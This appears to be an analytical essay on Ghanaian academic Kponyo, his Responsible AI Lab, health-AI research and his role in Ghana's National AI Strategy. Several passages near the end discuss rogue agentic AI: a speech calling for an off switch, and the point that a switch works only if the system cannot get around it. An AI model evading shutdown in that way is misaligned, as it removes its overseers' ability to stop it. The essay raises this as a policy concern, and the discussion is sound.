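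The article's account of the event is also doubtful. In *AI4SD Marks First Anniversary, showcases AI Innovation for Sustainable Dev't in Ghana*, written for the Ghana News Agency four days earlier, Amoh (2026) described an anniversary celebration at the Alliance Française in Accra. Boateng attributes nearly the same remarks to the French ambassador and Kponyo, but places them at a launch on the KNUST campus. He may have merged two events, since Modern Ghana reported an AI4SD conference at KNUST that week. But at the anniversary, KNUST's vice-chancellor was still asking funders to commit to a second phase, which would make little sense if France had just put 12 million euros into one.

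Kponyo made a similar appeal at an AI4SD conference in Paris, where he said it would be a shame not to continue. According to KNUST, he also signed a memorandum of understanding there with DataIA, the AI institute of Université Paris-Saclay, covering joint research, shared student supervision and staff exchanges. The French government also announced a letter of intent between DataIA and RAIL in the General Secretariat for Investment's *FRANCE 2030* (2026), a press release of 13 May. The letter is part of a plan for linked AI clusters in Benin, Ghana, Morocco, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa. Neither agreement has a published budget for RAIL.

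### The 2026 Winter School and the stroke scans

The new partnership's first large event on record was the RAIL-DATAIA Winter School on AI in healthcare, which KNUST launched in November 2026. The programme covered rare diseases, the search for a therapeutic vaccine against HPV (the virus behind most cervical cancer), public health in a changing climate, and detection of ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain.

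Kponyo said at the launch that KNUST researchers were testing AI on brain scans from Ghanaian patients. The aim is to support stroke diagnosis in hospitals with limited access to radiologists, according to Ghana MMA's *KNUST launches AI winter school to advance responsible healthcare innovation in Africa* (2026). Stroke patients need treatment fast because brain tissue dies quickly without blood. Doctors first need a scan to tell whether the stroke is a clot or a bleed, because drugs that dissolve clots can make a bleed much worse. Software that flagged urgent scans could get patients treated sooner, but it could delay treatment if it missed a stroke, and early ischaemic strokes are often hard to see on the most common type of scan.

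He did not give the number of scans, the error rate or the hospital, so this is research and not yet a service to patients. Testing on local scans is the right way to start, because a model that performs well on the hospital data it learned from can perform badly on images from other machines and patients. Kponyo likewise warned that health AI trained on unrepresentative data "will fail our people".

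His broader argument for health AI was based on the shortage of staff. He estimated that Ghana had about one doctor for every ten thousand people and said AI could help with triage, early detection and remote consultations. He wanted it to support doctors and nurses without replacing them, protect patients' privacy, and reach communities beyond the big teaching hospitals. Reaching those communities may be the hardest of these aims, since hospitals with no radiologist are also likely to have the fewest scanners.

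### Why he made the move

No interview has been found in which Kponyo explains why he took up responsible AI. His account of the 2020 proposal describes how the lab got its funding. In a statement for IDRC, he presented RAIL as an answer to a shortage of AI skills and African data, but an engineer and teacher might give that reason for founding any AI lab, so any explanation of why he chose responsible AI in particular is inference.

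The biggest reason was probably that Kponyo was a dean in 2020. RAIN-Africa was an agreement between the Munich institute and his faculty, so the dean would have been the natural counterpart whatever his speciality. The Munich side already had an ethics institute and a working relationship with KNUST. Without that relationship, he might well have founded an AI lab, but perhaps wouldn't have included "responsible" in its name.

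His doctorate made him a credible partner, since he had worked with AI for years. But work on an algorithm that steers cars around traffic jams does not naturally lead to questions of bias or consent, and the first workshop came five years after his PhD.

RAIN-Africa began about six months before IDRC launched AI4D Africa, so money can't have started the move. But it does explain the scale of what followed. Kponyo called the first grant a "mustard seed" from which other projects could grow, and British and French money came later. The funders also wanted responsible AI in particular, which gave him good reason to stay with the subject.

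The move was also a smaller change than one might expect from the lab's name, because much of RAIL's work is applied engineering, on crops, power grids, wheelchairs and scans, and Kponyo already had colleagues at KNUST who could do it. FACETS and the policy work were a bigger change for him.

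## What has he argued about AI, and what was his part in Ghana's AI strategy?

Kponyo's main policy work has been on Ghana's National AI Strategy, which President John Dramani Mahama launched on 24 April 2026. KNUST says he and RAIL played a leading part in it. Government documents confirm that RAIL helped, but they also show that other organisations had built most of the framework before RAIL began coordinating a revision in 2025.

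### The call for a strategy in 2022

In March 2022, RAIL brought together experts in technology, data and policy to discuss ethical principles for AI in Ghana. According to MyJoyOnline, Kponyo told them the country had poor data infrastructure, weak cybersecurity, too few skilled people, high costs and no clear national AI strategy. He recommended a National AI Advisory Expert Group, a formal framework for a strategy, and a committee to oversee its implementation.

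The government had already started on one. The Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation's *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023), the earlier version of the document, dates the first workshop, where a steering committee agreed on the mission and vision, to the same month. More workshops and about 40 expert interviews followed from May to October. Kponyo may not have known about this work, but his advice on oversight may have reached the drafters, since they consulted RAIL.

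They did not give it a leading role, though. The ministry worked with GIZ, Smart Africa (an alliance of African governments) and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit that served as "knowledge partner". The acknowledgements name five people each from The Future Society and GIZ. KNUST, RAIL and RAIN-Africa appear in a long list of organisations consulted, and Kponyo's name does not appear at all.

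Sources disagree on the date of this version, but all place it well before April 2025. *Putting the Spotlight on Ghana's AI Strategy* (2024), by the Ghanaian non-profit Penplusbytes, dates its development to 2022. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says Ghana released it in October 2022, while a copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies, is dated October 2023.

### What RAIL did in 2025

Mahama's government took office in January 2025 and revived the strategy. In April, RAIL held a consultation in Accra with the communications ministry and the British High Commission. Kponyo, who called the work a "sacred duty", presented a draft strategy with eight pillars: education, jobs for young people, digital infrastructure, data, the AI community, adoption across the economy, applied research and the public sector.

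At the second consultation, in Kumasi on 23 April, he proposed an "AI-ready Ghana" training programme, wider AI education, partnerships with cloud computing companies and a Responsible AI Office to oversee the strategy. The third consultation, later that month, was for the judiciary. Representatives of the Ghana Bar Association warned of biased algorithms, misinformation and threats to the integrity of the courts, and called for AI to be regulated before it is deployed. Kponyo replied that AI must be "people-centred" and that the strategy would respect constitutional values.

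Kponyo had inherited most of the proposals he was presenting. The eight pillars, the training programme, the cloud partnerships and the office were all in the earlier version. A KNUST profile that reports his nickname, "Professor AI", and compares him to John the Baptist presents the proposals as the result of concerns he raised in 2022. The organisers didn't hide the earlier draft. According to KNUST, GIZ's Elikplim Sabblah mentioned it at the April talks.

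The Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) is much longer and more ambitious than the version before the revision.

| | Earlier version, 2023–2033 | Final version, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pillars | 8 | 8 |
| Key recommendations | 31 | 73, with a few repeats |
| Body in charge | Responsible AI Office | Responsible AI Authority |
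| Mission | Harness AI for inclusive growth | Harness "AI and AGI" for inclusive growth |
| New proposals | – | A national AI fund, a private AGI lab, and GhanaChat, a language model for government |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It is unclear who proposed adding it, or which of the other new recommendations came from RAIL.

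Much of the old text remained. The final vision statement is headed "Ghana 2035" but still describes a society transformed "By 2033". The methods chapter still lists the workshops and interviews of 2022 and leaves out the three consultations of April 2025, on which KNUST's account is largely based.

The ministry nevertheless gives RAIL more credit in the final version. It lists the lab among five supporting bodies, with GIZ, Britain's FCDO, the Data Protection Commission and MinoHealth AI Labs, a Ghanaian company. It also thanks The Future Society for "leading policy analysis". Modern Ghana reported that Mahama named RAIL among the collaborators at the launch. The Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications' *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026) leaves RAIL out, but it seems to describe the older version, since it gives the strategy's dates as 2023 to 2033.

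KNUST's later claim of a "pivotal role in drafting" the strategy is therefore too strong. KNUST was more accurate at the time, when it wrote in April 2025 that RAIL was steering the strategy's "review and adoption". That was still substantial work, because a new government can easily abandon its predecessor's draft. Kponyo was more modest than his university, which reported him saying at the launch that the strategy was "not the product of a single office".

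### From approval to implementation

KNUST had expected the strategy's rollout by June 2025, but the final text is dated December 2025. Engmann (2026), of the Ghanaian outlet Citi Newsroom, reported that the minister, Samuel Nartey George, announced Cabinet approval in February 2026. At the launch, Mahama promised 250 million dollars for an AI computing centre and 20 million for the early rollout.

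These sums are small next to the strategy's targets. The ministry wants Ghana to have a computing capacity of 10²¹ operations a second by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. A top AI chip performs more than 10¹⁵, so the 2027 target would take several hundred thousand of them. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $250 million would buy several thousand, perhaps a hundredth of the number needed, before paying for a building or electricity. Kponyo has repeated the ambition to make Ghana a leading AI hub by 2035, but the computing targets are out of reach at this level of spending.

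The oversight he had asked for in 2022 was also still a plan at the launch. The Information Services Department's *Gov’t Launches National AI Strategy 2025-2035* describes a Responsible AI Office the government intended to establish. The strategy refers to it as an authority, calls for it to be running within the first year, and suggests that the Data Protection Commission host it at first. It also recommends a separate National AI Office with overlapping duties. No notice has turned up that either body has opened, or that the government has appointed the expert group Kponyo proposed.

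*Ghana’s National AI Strategy Looks Great On Paper*, an analysis on the Ghanaian technology site Tech Labari, argues that the authority will need a steady budget, real independence and the power to make ministries cooperate. The last will probably be the hardest, because a new agency would have to instruct ministers who outrank its director. The Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *Ghana Launches National AI Strategy to Drive Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (2026) lists RAIL among the partners that will support implementation, so the lab may have some further influence.

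### Cost, privacy and African data

Kponyo's public positions have changed little. He argued for affordable AI at the seventh annual Black in AI workshop in New Orleans, almost certainly in December 2023. He said AI could widen the gap between rich and poor, so developers should not be "driven by profits" and should find ways to cut costs without making systems less reliable. MyJoyOnline's report doesn't include a proposal for who would pay. Foreign donors have funded RAIL so far, and the ministry lists the limited sustainability of donor-funded projects among the threats to Ghana's AI sector.

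In a statement that probably dates from 2023 or 2024, when RAIL was planning its second phase, he argued that protecting users' privacy builds trust and reduces harm, and that the effort would lead to further innovation. Alongside his remarks, MyJoyOnline reported that 36 of 55 African countries had data protection legislation, but only 24 of those had an agency to enforce it.

He has argued most persistently for what he calls Afrocentric datasets. At a training session for members of Ghana's parliamentary committee on communications, he said that most of the data used to train AI models came from Western sources, which made the models biased and left Africans out. He was still calling for a national strategy then, and also for an AI council, though MyJoyOnline's report of the session is undated. His publications on this theme include *Techno-neocolonialism* (2024) and *We need Afrocentric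 datasets for inclusive AI growth* (2025).

The technical point is sound, for the same reason that KNUST researchers are testing stroke software on Ghanaian scans. Local data can reduce a model's mistakes, but it doesn't make a country independent if a foreign company still owns the model and the computers it runs on. Building better African datasets also often means collecting more information about Africans, including medical scans and voices, in countries where privacy laws may go unenforced. His positions on data and privacy are compatible only if the collectors get real consent and keep the data secure.

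The scale is also daunting. The strategy's target is a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of Ghanaian data by 2030, or roughly 30,000 for every person in the country.

### The speech of October 2025

Kponyo's strongest warning was against governments handing decisions to algorithms. He gave it on 15 October 2025, at a pan-African AI conference that RAIL organised at KNUST and he co-chaired, and said that some governments had even appointed AI agents as cabinet ministers. Albania had announced a virtual minister for public procurement the month before.

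Kponyo said AI needed guardrails so that it did not pose "an existential threat to humanity". He wanted human oversight of every deployment and "safeguards to pull the plug should an agentic AI go rogue", according to *Africa Must Not Surrender Its Humanity to Machines*, a report in the Ghanaian weekly The Spectator. An agentic AI carries out tasks on its own, for example by running programs or sending messages, instead of only answering questions.

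In AI safety, "existential" usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Kponyo may have used the word more loosely, because his examples were about governments giving up decisions that people should make. But his demand for an off switch addresses loss of control, and few African officials or university leaders have raised that risk so directly.

An off switch only works if someone notices the problem in time and the system can't get around the switch. The most capable models run on computers abroad, so Ghana's government could cut off its own access to one but could not shut it down. The government would also need another way to run any service that depended on the model, or officials would hesitate to use the switch.

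He was just as enthusiastic about building AI. In the same speech he called Africa's median age of 19 an advantage and urged African academics abroad to come home.

### An African agenda for AI safety

Two months earlier, Kponyo had co-authored a fuller treatment of AI's dangers. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue that global debates on AI safety have largely left Africa out. Kponyo is tenth of 25 authors, four of them from KNUST, so the paper reflects views he endorses rather than ideas he originated. Another co-author is Matthew Smith of IDRC, which was RAIL's first funder.

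The paper divides risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic harm, following the International AI Safety Report of 2025. Malicious use covers surveillance, fraud and election interference. In one Ghanaian case, OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments during a presidential election campaign. Malfunction includes unreliable and biased systems, such as face-analysis software with an error rate of 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women. Systemic harm comes from AI's wider effects on jobs and the environment. AI could automate the outsourced office work that brings Ghana about 200 million dollars, and discarded electronics already pile up at Agbogbloshie in Accra.

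A section on "loss of control" deals mainly with autonomous weapons, private military contractors and terrorists who might hijack military systems. It contains little about the kind of rogue agent Kponyo discussed in his October speech, which acts against its own operators.

The paper's best-known figure is that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8 per cent) showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The standard was low, because a country counted if there was evidence of any one of a government framework, a government action or an initiative by anyone outside government. Only Kenya had all three. The data, from the Global Index on Responsible AI, covers November 2021 to November 2023, so it was nearly two years old on publication and misses the recent wave of national strategies.

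Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

- Base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm.
- Set up an African AI Safety Institute to test models and study risks on the continent.
- Teach the public about AI, in schools and through campaigns.
- Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
- Hold a yearly forum on AI safety under the African Union, the bloc of 55 African states, for at least ten years.

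The language tests look like the best place to start. They need speakers and data more than expensive computers, and foreign laboratories have little commercial reason to build them for smaller languages. The institute would be harder because evaluating the most capable models requires advanced computing, and Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, according to the paper. The paper gives no budget for any of the five.

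### The United Nations and the telecommunication union

Kponyo took similar themes to the United Nations in May 2025 as an invited speaker, with no power over its decisions. MyJoyOnline announced that he would join a panel on AI in the Global South on 6 May, at a special meeting of the Economic and Social Council, the UN body for economic and social policy. The next day he was to speak at the council's forum on science and technology, in a session on making AI accessible and inclusive. The Responsible AI Lab later reported that he had addressed the forum and contributed to an interactive discussion.

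His role at the International Telecommunication Union lasts longer, and it is the international role closest to his original field of telecommunications engineering. The union appointed him to its new Academic Advisory Body for Emerging Technologies, which advises on how research should inform policy, according to a KNUST report by Asravor. The body's co-chairs are Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, a former UN under-secretary-general, and Christopher Yoo, an American law professor. The appointment probably dates from 2025, since Kponyo was still dean of the quality office and the union's letter mentioned its 160-year history. He reportedly also chairs the body's working group on AI, but the report of his appointment doesn't mention this.

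### Wiafe's challenge: is AI relevant to Ghana?

On 2 July 2026 Isaac Wiafe, a computer scientist at the University of Ghana, gave an inaugural lecture called "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana". The lecture was not a reply to Kponyo, and its argument was milder than its title. According to the Ghanaian Times' *Prof. Isaac Wiafe calls for human-centred AI to drive Ghana’s development* (2026), he said that AI would be relevant only if it addressed the country's real problems.

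Wiafe and Kponyo agree on most of the remedies. The University of Ghana's *AI Must Serve Ghana’s Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence* reports that Wiafe wants investment in Ghanaian data, talent, shared computing and university research, so that the country creates AI and doesn't just consume it. Kponyo has asked for nearly all of this.

Kponyo and Wiafe differ over what holds Ghana back. Kponyo usually points to missing inputs, such as data, skills and money, and has urged politicians to aim for "an AI-driven economy". Wiafe thinks that technology often fails because people and institutions don't act on it. For example, AI can predict a flood, but the prediction doesn't help if officials respond late or residents stay put. He also studied minibus drivers, hairdressers, food vendors and other informal workers, and found that many had heard of AI but very few understood how it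 could help their businesses.

Kponyo could answer that RAIL chooses local problems and that its crop disease tool gives farmers remedies in their own languages. That partly meets the objection, but a farmer who gets the right diagnosis still has to trust it and afford the treatment, and there is little public evidence on whether users changed what they did. Wiafe has the better argument on this point, and by his own test for the lab, Kponyo should collect that evidence.

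### Do African governments neglect AI safety?

The other challenge came the same month from Iluobe and Selvan (2026). In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, they examined 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They read each document in full and rated it by hand. All the strategies gave high priority to development, but attention to safety varied widely and went mostly to near-term harms such as disinformation, bias and privacy violations.

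Iluobe and Selvan rated safety "medium-high" in Ghana's strategy and "medium" in its speeches, while six of the 13 national strategies scored "low". These ratings are judgements, and the study reports no check on whether another reader would have given the same ones.

Their main complaint is about what they call structural risks: power concentrated in a few companies or states, weaker democratic control, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced AI that pursues goals of its own. They reject the argument that poor countries must deal with more urgent needs first. They argue that some of AI's harms have already arrived and that choices made now about infrastructure and rules will be hard to reverse.

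Kponyo partly agrees with them. They cite the safety paper he co-wrote, which proposes a continental institute and forum, the kind of international engagement they want. But he could object that they understate Ghana's concern about dependence. Data sovereignty is a recurring theme in the final strategy, and one purpose of GhanaChat is to stop officials from sending confidential information to foreign AI systems.

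He has no such answer on advanced AI. The final strategy includes AGI in its mission and recommends helping to create a Ghanaian AGI lab that competes globally. Its chapter on risks is nearly the same as in the earlier version. It covers bias, privacy, deepfakes, surveillance and job losses, but not the risk of an AI system escaping human control. Kponyo warned of that risk in October 2025, two months before the date on the final text. The strategy, which his lab coordinated, also has no plan for the off switch he asked for. He may have raised the issue with the ministry and lost the argument, or he may have seen it as a matter for the future authority.
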